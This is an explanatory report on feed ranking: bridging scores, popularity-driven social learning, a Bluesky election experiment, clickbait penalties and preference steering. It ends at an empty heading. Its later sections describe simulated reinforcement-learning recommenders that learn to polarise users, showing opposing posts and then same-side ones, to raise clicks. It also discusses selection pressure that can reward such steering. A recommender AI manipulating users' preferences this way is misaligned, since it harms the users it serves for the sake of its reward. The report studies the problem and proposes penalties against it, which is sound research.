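The Community Notes algorithm chooses labels for disputed posts, and several conditions that help it are absent when a feed has to choose the posts themselves.

Contributors rate whether a note is helpful, but most people who read a feed don't rate the posts in it. A platform would have to infer their approval from likes, reposts or occasional surveys rather than from replies, which often signal disagreement.

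A note that fails to win agreement stays hidden, and the post appears without it. A feed has to fill every place, so it can't reject nine posts out of ten for lack of agreement. Bridging would more naturally be one term in the ranking formula:

New score = engagement score + b × bridging score

With X's August 2026 weights, A has an engagement score of 0.10 and B has 0.23. If the bridging score is the minimum of left-wing and right-wing approval, A ranks first once b exceeds 0.57. With the geometric mean, b must exceed 0.84, because that rule gives B some credit for its popularity on the left. Adding a bridging term to the engagement score also keeps the feed personal. Community Notes gives each note one score for everybody, and a feed ranked only by that kind of score would look the same to every user.

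Posts leave X's feed after 48 hours, so the platform cannot wait a day for ratings and would have to predict what each side will think. Good predictions require reactions from both sides, but a left-wing author's posts mostly reach left-wing followers. The platform could collect these reactions by showing each new post to a small sample of the other side, though for B this would mean showing an attack to some of its targets.

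The most common objection to bridging feeds is that they would be bland. If 60% of each side likes a kitten video, it scores 0.60 under all three rules and beats both A and B. Ovadya and Thorburn note that puppy videos could raise a platform's measured bridging without improving political discussion. Community Notes largely avoids this problem because every note is about a post that somebody considers misleading. A feed could apply the bridging term only to political posts, or compare posts only with others on the same subject, so that A competes with B rather than with the kitten video.

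Restricting the bridging term to politics doesn't remove the incentive for false balance. Suppose one party blocked a housing bill. An accurate report is approved by 40% of one side and 20% of the other, while a post blaming both parties equally is approved by 35% of each. All three rules rank the false post first because bridging, like a penalty on hostility, doesn't measure accuracy.

Facebook has tried the approach on comments, which are an easier case because everyone in a thread is reacting to the same post. In 2020 the company studied comments that politically diverse users approved of. Internal documents made public by Frances Haugen, a former employee, describe experiments that used positive reactions from diverse users to find constructive conversations. It takes field tests of bridging rankers to find out whether reading such comments improves feelings towards the other side.

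### Which divide should count?

Community Notes gives each rater a single viewpoint number. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension in 2022, but it barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. The program then had a few thousand raters, all in the United States, and Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as it grew. Selvam and colleagues report that X still uses one dimension.

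The algorithm learns whichever divide best explains the ratings. In the United States, that is largely the divide between left and right. An expert who advised the Oversight Board pointed out that in another country it might be a disagreement about a football star. The algorithm would then reward agreement between the star's fans and critics, even if the country's dangerous divisions were religious or ethnic.

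A ranking that considers only one divide can also reward prejudice shared by both sides. Suppose a post falsely accuses a religious minority of spreading disease, and 40% of left-wing and 45% of right-wing readers approve of it. Its minimum is 0.40, well above A's 0.25. The Oversight Board warns that prejudice shared by larger groups could act as the "bridge", especially where few contributors belong to the minority. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majority groups dominate Community Notes in India in this way, though the Board considers the evidence too limited to show how common the problem is.

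Counting the minority as a separate group would help here. If 1% of its members approved of the post, the minimum would fall to 0.01. But the same veto could suppress an accurate report that the minority disliked, and every group the platform adds can only lower a post's minimum or leave it unchanged. With enough groups, only uncontroversial posts would score well. The experts who advised the Board saw no technical obstacle to modelling several divides at once. The difficulty is the political judgement of which groups should be able to hold back a post.

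*Prosocial Media*, a 2025 paper by Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn and colleagues, proposes using the divisions within each community rather than one divide for the whole platform. Users belong to many overlapping communities, some that they join openly and others that the platform infers from shared attitudes. The platform would label a post "bridging" for a community if it wins agreement across that community's divisions, and "balancing" if it helps to represent the community's different perspectives equally. Post A might carry a label showing that both tenants and homeowners in the reader's city value it.

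The labels would show readers whose agreement a post has won, which Community Notes does not. Balancing would also leave room for sharply argued posts that could never win consensus, which answers part of the objection about blandness. Under the proposal, communities and individual users could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value. Wealthier communities might then gain more influence, so the proposal includes subsidies for underserved ones. Neither label would establish that a post is true, because a community can agree across its internal divisions and still be wrong.

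## Can a feed help people learn accurately from one another?

Accurate social learning means forming true beliefs from what other people post. These beliefs can be about the world, such as whether a housing bill would lower rents, or about people, such as how many users share the contempt in post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters.

Readers learn from the mix of posts in their feed as well as from each post. Community Notes can correct a false post, but a lopsided selection of accurate posts can still mislead readers.

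### Why a feed gives a biased sample

In a 2023 article, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues argued that engagement ranking exploits habits that normally help people learn. People pay particular attention to information that comes from prestigious sources, concerns their own group, or has moral or emotional force. This makes sense in a small community, where someone with a reputation for skill is usually worth copying and a neighbour's outrage may be a warning about a cheat.

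Engagement ranking shows more of these posts because they hold attention, whether or not they contain anything worth learning. Brady told Kellogg Insight that feeds become "saturated with this information". Readers may then conclude that other people are angrier, more polarised and more tolerant of extreme views than those people really are.

That conclusion requires readers to treat their feed as a fair sample of what people think, which could mislead them. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 users, 10 are hostile and post 20 times a day, while the other 990 are civil and post once every two days. The hostile users are 1% of the platform but write about 29% of its posts.

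| What the reader counts | Hostile share |
|---|---|
| Users | 1% |
| All posts | 29% |
| Posts in a feed that favours hostile posts two to one | 45% |

Ranking accounts for the increase from 29% to 45%, but most of the distortion comes from how often the hostile users post. A chronological feed would remove only the effect of ranking, so it would accurately reflect the platform's posts but still overrepresent the hostile users.

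### When popularity helps and when it misleads

On questions of fact, popularity can be useful evidence. Dasaratha and He (2022), in *Learning from Viral Information*, a theoretical paper that the two economists revised in June 2026, ask how much weight a feed should give it. Their model has a question with two possible answers, only one of them true, and works as follows:

1. Users arrive one at a time. Each brings a new post, which supports the true answer with probability q. The model assumes that q is above one half, so posts are right more often than wrong.
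2. The platform shows each user K posts from the existing pool. It fills each place by popularity with probability λ, the "virality weight", and at random with probability 1 − λ.
3. The user works out which answer is more likely and endorses C of the posts, hoping to endorse true ones.
4. Each endorsement adds a point to the post's popularity score, which starts at 1. In a draw by popularity, a post with twice the score is twice as likely to appear.

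The rule does not depend on a post's content. Suppose the pool contained only post A, the explanation of a housing bill, with 9 endorsements, and post B, with 29. Their scores would be 10 and 30. B would fill half the places at λ = 0 and three-quarters at λ = 1.

Popularity helps users learn from one another because an endorsement reflects more than one person's information. Someone who endorses a post has compared it with the other posts in their feed, and the people who endorsed those posts did the same. A few popular posts can therefore sum up the knowledge of many users.

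A feed that shows more of what users endorse can also lock in a mistake. If the earliest posts are false, users endorse false posts, the feed shows more of them, and later users reach the same wrong conclusion. Dasaratha and He quote a 2009 Reddit blog post that describes a similar loop, in which a comment with a few early upvotes moves to the top, where more people see it and vote for it.

To find out when such a mistake lasts, let x be the share of all popularity points that belong to true posts. The feed then contains this share of true posts:

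True posts in the feed = λx + (1 − λ)q

In a simplified example constructed for this report, 60% of new posts are true, and each user sees a very large number of posts and endorses one that agrees with the majority. Each visit adds two points to the pool, one for the user's new post and one for the endorsed post. The endorsed post is true if most of the feed is true, and false if most of it is false.

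When the feed is mostly true, x therefore settles at (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8. When it is mostly false, x moves toward (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.3. At x = 0.3, the share of true posts in the feed is 0.3λ + 0.6(1 − λ), or 0.6 − 0.3λ. The falsehood can persist only if this share is below one half, which requires λ to exceed one third.

| Weight on popularity (λ) | True posts in the feed, if users settle on the truth | True posts in the feed, if users settle on the falsehood |
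|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Cannot last |
| 0.2 | 64% | Cannot last |
| 0.4 | 68% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 42% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% |

Giving popularity a weight of up to one third only helps. Above that, more weight makes good outcomes better and bad ones worse, and early luck determines which occurs. In every row, 60% of the posts in the pool are true, but in the last column users mostly don't see the true ones.

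Dasaratha and He prove that the full model behaves the same way. When the weight on popularity is below a threshold, the feed always settles on the truth, and increasing the weight makes the feed more accurate. At the threshold, the chance of settling on a falsehood jumps from zero to a positive number, so a small change to the ranking formula could do a lot of damage. The threshold is about 0.76 in their main example, where users see seven posts and endorse three, and 55% of posts are accurate.

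That threshold is high because the feed is short. With only seven posts, users often see mostly true posts by chance even when false posts are more popular, and these users help to correct the error. If the same users saw an unlimited number of posts, the threshold would be about 0.12 by the calculation above. Longer feeds therefore don't protect users, because they make the more popular side more likely to hold the majority in each feed, whether it is right or wrong.

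The users in this model know how the feed works and allow for it. But they cannot see scores or dates, and a feed that has settled on a falsehood looks much like one that has settled on the truth. In simulations above the threshold, users settled on the falsehood more than 22% of the time. When they did, a user who had read the feed gave the true answer an average probability of less than 38%. Checking the most viral posts would not help either, because when users have settled on the falsehood, false posts are also more likely than true ones to go extremely viral.

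The model makes the optimistic assumption that users endorse what they believe. Dasaratha and He cite laboratory experiments in which people preferred to share news from trustworthy sources, and say that their results hold even if users have other motives, as long as they care enough about accuracy. Users who share B out of party loyalty aren't reporting a belief about any fact. The same problem arises if a platform counts angry replies towards a post's popularity, because people who think the post is false could then raise its score.

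### Adding popularity late

Dasaratha and He's remedy is to change λ over time. The platform shows posts at random (λ = 0) when an issue first comes up, then switches to ranking by popularity (λ = 1) once enough people have written and endorsed posts.

In the simplified case, 60% of the posts in the random feed are true, so readers see mostly true posts and endorse true ones. By the time the feed switches to ranking by popularity, true posts have close to 80% of the popularity points, and they then fill 80% of the feed. A platform that ranked by popularity from the start might also reach 80%, but it might instead end up at 30%.

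With enough users, the platform can make the risk of a false outcome arbitrarily small by extending the random period. The final accuracy is the highest any fixed weight could achieve. The rule uses only popularity and timing, so the platform never has to decide which answer is true. Dasaratha and He suggest that regulators could limit viral content early in a discussion and relax the limit later.

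This would be harder on real platforms, which would have to recognise that scattered posts concern the same new issue and decide when to switch. Early readers would get a less accurate feed than ranking by popularity might have produced. With X's 48-hour limit, the early period could take up much of a post's life.

The early posts also have to be independent. A hundred posts that repeat one rumour contain no more information than a single post, but a random draw would still give them a hundred chances to appear. Someone who wanted to spread a falsehood could fill the pool with posts repeating it before the switch. A platform could draw users at random and then pick one post from each, which would limit heavy posters but not a network of fake accounts.

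### Misinformation among like-minded users

In Dasaratha and He's model, everyone draws on the same pool and nobody has a political side. Other economists attribute the problem to who sees what. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) study a single article, possibly false, that passes from user to user. Users like the approval they get for sharing but don't want to be called out for spreading misinformation. People who share their politics are less likely to call them out.

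The platform in this model chooses the level of homophily, which is how far users mix mainly with people like themselves. A reliable article can spread across political lines without embarrassing anyone, but if an article is probably false, a platform that maximises engagement does best to show it to like-minded users, who will pass it on without challenging it. This effect is stronger when society is more polarised.

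The two models describe different faults, which call for different remedies and could both occur in a real feed. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, mixing left-wing and right-wing users would make it riskier to share a false article. Mixing would have no effect in Dasaratha and He's model, where users already share one pool and can still settle on a falsehood. Delaying the use of popularity would protect the users in that pool, but it would not change a platform's incentive to separate users.

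### Do different rankings change what people believe?

Jason Burton and colleagues tested this in an experiment with about 1,500 participants. They made simple changes to the rules for choosing and ordering posts, then compared the beliefs people formed. They presented the work at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, and the University of Copenhagen reported the main result under the title *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Burton concludes that engagement is not the only viable model for social media.

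This is more direct evidence on accuracy than most feed experiments offer, because they usually measure feelings, exposure or time spent. The controlled setting makes it possible to ask questions with known answers, but it is also a weakness, because participants are not scrolling through posts from friends and politicians during an election.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

A larger experiment, on a real platform, measured beliefs about people rather than about the world. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. All participants identified as Democrats or Republicans.

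| Feed | How it chose and ordered posts |
|---|---|
| Chronological | Newest first, from posts across the platform |
| Engagement | Popular posts from the past day and week that resembled posts the user had engaged with |
| Diversified extremity | As the engagement feed, but with political posts moved down if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and up if they were constructive |

Posts counted as toxic if Google's Perspective software rated them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Very frequent posters were those who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the top 1% of users.

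A pilot used a mild version of such a rule. It multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. Suppose the software gives post A a 0.1 probability of being toxic and a 0.7 probability of being constructive, and gives post B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. A's multiplier is then 1.013 and B's is 0.971. If B has 1,000 likes, A needs about 750 to overtake it.

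This small adjustment reduced the toxic share of the 250 top posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% the team found across Bluesky. The live version used predicted engagement instead of likes and added the penalty for frequent posters.

The team originally called this feed "representative". According to the study's peer-review file, referees objected that nothing in the rule made the feed representative in its topics or political balance. One suggested that a truly representative feed might be the most polarising of the three. The team dropped a quota for posts from the other party and changed the name.

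The paper's replies to the referees distinguish between representing posts and representing users, as in the example of the invented platform above. The penalty for frequent posters was meant to make the feed more representative of the platform's users.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The scoring rule contradicts this, because it counts toxicity against a political post. Because the experiment both limited frequent posters and penalised toxic posts, it cannot show how much each contributed to the result.

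### What the feeds contained

The engagement feed amplified hostility. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a press release, reports that moral outrage and political content were more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The 80% figure is probably for outrage, since Kellogg Insight gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election.

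Posts on Bluesky increased more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined after 1 September expressed slightly more outrage than earlier users. Comparing feeds within the same week is therefore more reliable than comparing the weeks before and after the election.

Platform-wide popularity seems to have contributed more to toxicity than users' own networks did. At its peak, the share of toxic posts reached 15.8% among posts from outside participants' networks, compared with 10.0% among posts from inside them. The two groups of posts also came from different authors, so popularity may not explain the whole gap.

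The redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed, but the chronological feed came closest to the true mix of posts on Bluesky. The redesigned feed still showed more moral, emotional and group-related content than Bluesky as a whole, though less than the engagement feed. It started from a pool of popular posts, and reordering that pool could not make it typical of the platform.

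It also showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such content. Brady and colleagues found two likely causes. About 10% of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, typically by adding an angry sentence to a reasoned argument, and the engagement feed promoted these posts. Frequent posters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts on average than other users, so penalising frequent posters removed some of both.

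### What users believed about one another

Each week, participants estimated how common certain kinds of posts were on Bluesky and how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. The researchers compared the frequency estimates with a large daily sample of Bluesky posts, and the acceptability estimates with what participants themselves considered acceptable.

The next table gives the results before the election, adjusted for how often people logged in. A positive error means users of the chronological feed guessed too high. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the guesses were in the other feeds.

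| Belief | Error, chronological feed | Engagement feed | Redesigned feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political | +37 points | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Share of posts that are toxic | +33 points | −3.8 | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Share of posts that are emotional | −12 points | −1.1 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts | +2 points (not significant) | −5.2 | −1.8 (not significant) |

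The errors in the first column are far larger than any effect of the feeds. About 6% of Bluesky's posts were toxic, yet people whose feed closely matched the platform overestimated that share by about 33 percentage points. Perhaps people remember toxic posts more easily, or had formed their estimates elsewhere. Eight weeks with a feed more representative of the platform did not give them a realistic picture of it.

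The engagement feed also slightly lowered users' estimates of how common political and toxic posts were, even though it showed them more of these posts. This is the opposite of what the 2023 argument predicts, and it made the estimates slightly more accurate. The study's supplement describes the combined result as a loss of accuracy, but positive scores in the study mean overestimates, which suggests that accuracy improved. These differences were no longer significant after the election.

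Unexpectedly, users of the engagement feed also underestimated how accepting others were of toxic posts. (Northwestern University quotes Brady describing the opposite error, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight both report an underestimate.) Brady's explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that toxic posts often attract visible objections, so a reader who sees many fights may conclude that the community disapproves.

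One of the referees pointed out a problem with this measure before the study began. A feed might change both what people find acceptable and what they think others accept, which could leave the gap between the two unchanged. The results partly support this concern. Before the election, users of the engagement feed became less accepting of toxic posts themselves, by 4.2 points, and their estimate of other people's acceptance fell by 5.2. Compared with the views of people on the same feed, their error would have changed by only about one point.

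The results fit the prediction better for partisan animosity. Compared with people who had the chronological feed, those with the engagement feed thought their own political side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. According to one referee's summary, people with the chronological feed also reported less animosity themselves, an outcome the team treated as exploratory. Participants' positions on six policy issues, including abortion and gun control, did not become more or less extreme.

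The redesigned feed's main success was in helping users estimate what others would find acceptable. Before the election, their estimates were 3.4 points higher than those of people with the engagement feed, and closer to the truth. After the election, the difference was 3.1 points and not quite statistically significant. The researchers ran many tests and did not correct the main ones for the risk of chance findings. They argued that they had predicted the direction of each effect in advance, but a referee did not see how this solved the problem. Because the result is so close to the usual cut-off for significance, it needs to be replicated.

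Users of the redesigned feed were no more accurate than users of the engagement feed at estimating how common political and toxic posts were. At a referee's request, the team checked whether accuracy improved where the redesign had removed more moral, emotional and group-related content. It did not, but large and small removals differed by only about 2.5 percentage points of the feed, so a much bigger change might still have an effect.

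### Did people behave differently?

The main analysis found no evidence that the engagement feed made participants more likely to like, share or write toxic or political posts, or that the redesigned feed made them less likely to do so. In a supplementary analysis, engagement with toxic posts was 1.6 percentage points lower among people with the engagement feed than among those with the chronological one.

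Hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts. A small minority wrote and promoted most of the hostile content, and ranking then showed it to everyone else. If that pattern is general, a platform could reduce the amount of hostile content most people see by changing how it treats a few accounts, without having to change other users' habits.

The small number of interactions also makes the null result imprecise. In reply to a referee, the researchers calculated that, for most kinds of content, they could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%. Engagement with some of these posts could therefore have risen by half without being detected.

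People with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement feed, and the three groups logged in about equally often. The researchers had required everyone to log in twice a day and to engage at least three times a week, so the login figures are weak evidence of whether people would choose to keep using such a feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, and they had joined a platform that advertises control over their feeds, which may have made them unusually willing to try a new one.

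## How can a system be kept from manipulating its users?

An author can manipulate readers with a misleading headline, and platforms use classifiers to find such posts and rank them lower. A recommender can also manipulate its users by changing what they want. It might draw a casual reader of political news towards partisan fights, for example, because partisans are easier to keep engaged. Every post it shows could be honest, so a classifier that checks posts one at a time would not detect this manipulation.

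Manipulation also steers people away from rational thinking, according to the definition in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models change people's beliefs. Clickbait easily fits this definition. A ranking formula is harder to classify because it has no obvious intentions and influences people only by choosing what they see.

### Clickbait and engagement bait

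In 2014, Facebook defined clickbait as links whose headlines encourage people to click without telling them much about what they will see (reported by O'Donovan, 2014, for Nieman Lab). Engagement bait is a direct request for a reaction, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!"

In 2014 Facebook chose to detect clickbait from readers' behaviour rather than headlines' wording. One signal was how long people spent reading an article after clicking, since a quick return to the feed suggests that the headline promised too much. By 2017 the company distinguished headlines that withhold information from those that exaggerate, according to Bilton (2017). For post A, the explanation of a housing bill, "You won't believe what this bill does" would withhold information, and "This bill will destroy your town" would exaggerate.

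To detect engagement bait, Facebook trained a classifier on hundreds of thousands of posts that its staff had reviewed and categorised. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) explains that the company demotes individual posts that use the tactic, and demotes pages more strictly if they use it repeatedly. Requests for help or advice, such as an appeal about a missing child, are exempt. By January 2019 Facebook had extended the rule from English to 22 other languages, and to comments and the audio of videos.

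Meta seems to have kept its rules against clickbait links and engagement bait when it dropped fourteen other reasons for demoting content in July 2025. Its *Content Distribution Guidelines* list the dropped reasons, which include "suspicious virality" but neither of those two. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X also uses its Grok model to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme.

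A clickbait penalty has to be large enough to cancel the score a post gains from the bait. The simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces gives a comment a weight of 3 and the probability of clickbait a weight of −10. If a clickbait headline raises the chance of a comment by 4 percentage points, the post gains 0.12, which the penalty cancels once the estimated probability of clickbait rises by 1.2 points. With such a heavy weight, a small error can also outweigh an honest post's predicted engagement. If the model gave A's honest headline a 5% chance of being clickbait, A would lose 0.5, far more than the 0.13 it gains from predicted likes and comments.

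People who post also adapt to the penalty. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they learn from ranking which posts spread, and gradually change what they post. A classifier trained on older engagement bait will therefore miss some of the newer kinds.

Clickbait may do the most harm to honest authors who use it. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. Clickbait styling made posts seem less credible, and the effect was larger for accurate posts than for false ones. Participants also said they were less likely to like, comment on or share posts in this style. These were stated intentions about invented posts, and people may still click on headlines they distrust.

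### Why a longer objective can reward steering

Suppose a user's interest in partisan fights starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feed that doesn't change this interest gets 10 interactions in each of ten sessions. A second feed shows more fights than the user currently wants, so it gets 8 interactions in each of the first five sessions. By then the user's interest has risen to 0.8, and the feed gets 14 interactions in each of the last five.

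| Sessions counted | Interactions, user left alone | Interactions, user steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | 80 | 82 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 |

At the start, a system that maximises interactions in the current session would not steer, because steering would reduce them by 2. Steering increases the total only if the objective counts at least eight sessions. Many systems count every future session but give later ones less weight. Over these ten sessions, steering would then increase the weighted total if each session counted more than about 87% as much as the one before.

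Here the feed changes the user's preferences, whereas in the two-selves model the platform exploits impulses the user already has. The steering would therefore count as a success even under a perfect measure of what the user wants at the end.

### Can systems learn to steer?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can get better at predicting clicks either by modelling its users more accurately or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is "present" whenever doing so would raise the system's score. It is "hidden" if the way the system learns prevents it from discovering this, as when it trains only on immediate results.

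Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the learner's score in the current round and adds a full point in the next. A learner that trains only on the current round should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary learners hardly ever did. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers in a group with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners then often cooperated, although each still trained only on the current round, because the outer loop favoured those that benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

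Companies select in a similar way when they compare versions of a feed over 6 to 12 months and keep the one with the best retention. A ranking model that predicts only the next click could still come to steer users if steering helped its version win. The game shows only that such selection can have this effect, and a company tests far fewer versions than an automated outer loop does.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. They tried rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the simulated feed.

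Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. The simulation assumed that posts from the opposing side made users more loyal to their own side.

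The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it did the following:

1. It spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations finding out the user's politics, mostly with left-wing and centrist posts.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked on but which strengthened their left-wing loyalty.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on.

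The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and did not steer the centrist, whose views its choices couldn't change. A much simpler recommender, which tried sources at random and then kept to the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Steering was therefore not necessary for high engagement, but the more complex recommender learned to do it each time the researchers repeated the training.

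The result depends on the assumption that seeing posts from the opposing side polarises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite experimental evidence for this, but Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in attitudes when they raised the share of opposing sources in Facebook feeds. The simulation shows only what a system could learn if users did become polarised this way.

It is also unclear how many platforms use such systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and others had begun to adopt reinforcement learning, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes these methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. If the later account is right, selection by long-run retention may be the more immediate risk.

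Feeds can also shift users' preferences without any planning. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, simulated a recommender that chose content based on users' past engagement and viewing time, while users' opinions changed in response to what they watched. Populations that began with neutral opinions were the most susceptible to polarisation. Removing the incentive to steer users would not prevent this kind of drift.

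### Penalising predicted shifts

A platform could instead penalise the system for the change it causes in a user's interests. In the worked example, steering gains 10 interactions and moves the user's interest by 0.3. With a penalty of c interactions per unit of shift, the steering feed scores 110 − 0.3c, compared with 100 without steering, so c must exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, to remove the gain. At c = 20 the steering feed still scores higher, at 104, while at c = 50 it scores lower, at 95.

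The platform can't observe preferences directly, and it would rather know about a harmful shift before it releases a new system than afterwards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method for both problems:

1. Collect records of what past systems showed users and what those users chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's changing preferences from these records. The designers must assume a rule that links preferences to choices, and the model learns which preferences would best explain the choices people made.
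3. Simulate users with the proposed system. The model predicts a choice, updates the user's preferences, predicts the next choice, and so on.
4. Simulate the same users with a trusted baseline, such as a feed of random posts.
5. Train the new system to earn engagement while staying close to the baseline.

For the last step, Carroll and colleagues judge each choice by three sets of preferences:

Score = E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eᵣ

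E is the choice's value according to the preferences the user has developed with the new system. E₀ is its value according to the user's starting preferences, and Eᵣ is its value according to the preferences the user would have developed if shown random posts. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and both were 1 in the experiments.

Suppose post B, the attack on the other party's voters, was worth 0.5 to a user at first and is worth 0.8 after steering. Post A is worth 0.65 throughout, and random posts would have left both posts at their initial values. B scores higher than A on current preferences alone, 0.8 to 0.65, but A scores higher when all three terms are added, 1.95 to 1.8. The system therefore gains less from creating a taste for B.

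Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table compares a system that considered only the next step with two that planned ahead.

| System | Engagement (E) | By starting preferences (E₀) | By random-feed preferences (Eᵣ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
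| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the planning system got the most engagement by serving content that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised planning system, and 8% compared with the system that considered only the next step, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

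In these tests the systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real platform would have to train on its learned model of users, so the team tested that too. The penalised system still scored far higher, but the learned model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one. The model's estimate of the sum of that system's three scores was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. A platform could therefore use such a model to choose between systems, but a good score from the model would not prove that a system was safe.

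The researchers designed the simulation to reward steering users' preferences, by making users with certain preferences easier to predict. They also warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

### What happened with real users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a large short-video platform encouraged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Users in the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night, and 2.18% more overall, than a randomly chosen control group. The experiment did not test the penalty, but it shows how hard it can be to predict users' responses.

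The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders revealed this demand, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content.

A model trained on earlier records might have missed the effect, since those records contained few examples of how these users responded to celebrities. An evaluation that ended with the campaign would have missed its lasting effects. The case also raises a problem for any penalty on shifts, because users could behave in much the same way whether the system discovered their taste for celebrity videos, as Luo and colleagues believe, or created it. Even if the preference was real, these viewers may not have wanted to indulge it at 3 a.m.

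### Which changes should the system pay for?

People's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Suppose the user in the worked example gets a job in local government, which would raise their interest in political argument from 0.5 to 0.7 without any steering. A third feed suppresses the new interest and gets 97 interactions. The next table applies a penalty of 120 per unit of difference from each baseline.

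| Feed | Interactions | Final interest | Score, starting interest as baseline (0.5) | Score, unsteered interest as baseline (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | 100 | 0.7 | 76 | 100 |
| Steers | 110 | 0.8 | 74 | 98 |
| Suppresses the new interest | 97 | 0.5 | 97 | 73 |

If the penalty measures change from the user's starting interest, the feed that suppresses change scores best, even though the penalty was meant to protect the user. Measuring from the interest the user would have developed without steering avoids this, but the platform has to estimate that baseline. The penalty must also be heavier, with the threshold rising from about 33 to 100, because steering adds only 0.1 to the change that would have happened anyway.

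Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all available content and choose freely among it. As a practical substitute, they use people who are shown random posts. But a random feed reflects whatever people publish, and a few hostile users can write a large share of a platform's posts, so the preferences such a feed produces are not neutral either.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have settled preferences that a system could leave unchanged. They review evidence that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and that people form them partly through the tools they use. They therefore propose that designers govern a system's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Designers would limit how far the system may depart from a baseline and check whether the resulting changes are coherent, well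 informed and endorsed by the person on reflection.

These checks matter because a shift score doesn't measure what caused the change. One person's interest in a housing bill may rise from 0.5 to 0.8 because they read good evidence about it, and another's because a stream of insults made them angry. The penalty would be the same for both. Public health campaigns and schools also try to change preferences, and few people object when someone loses the desire to smoke. Brown adds that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, if they can control the system and learn why it chose an item.

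A platform could exempt changes that users have asked for, such as becoming more interested in a language they are learning. It could also ask users later whether they welcome a change. Their answers would not fully settle the matter, since a user whom the feed has made a committed partisan may sincerely approve of the result. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking about a preference can help form it.

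### Removing the incentive instead

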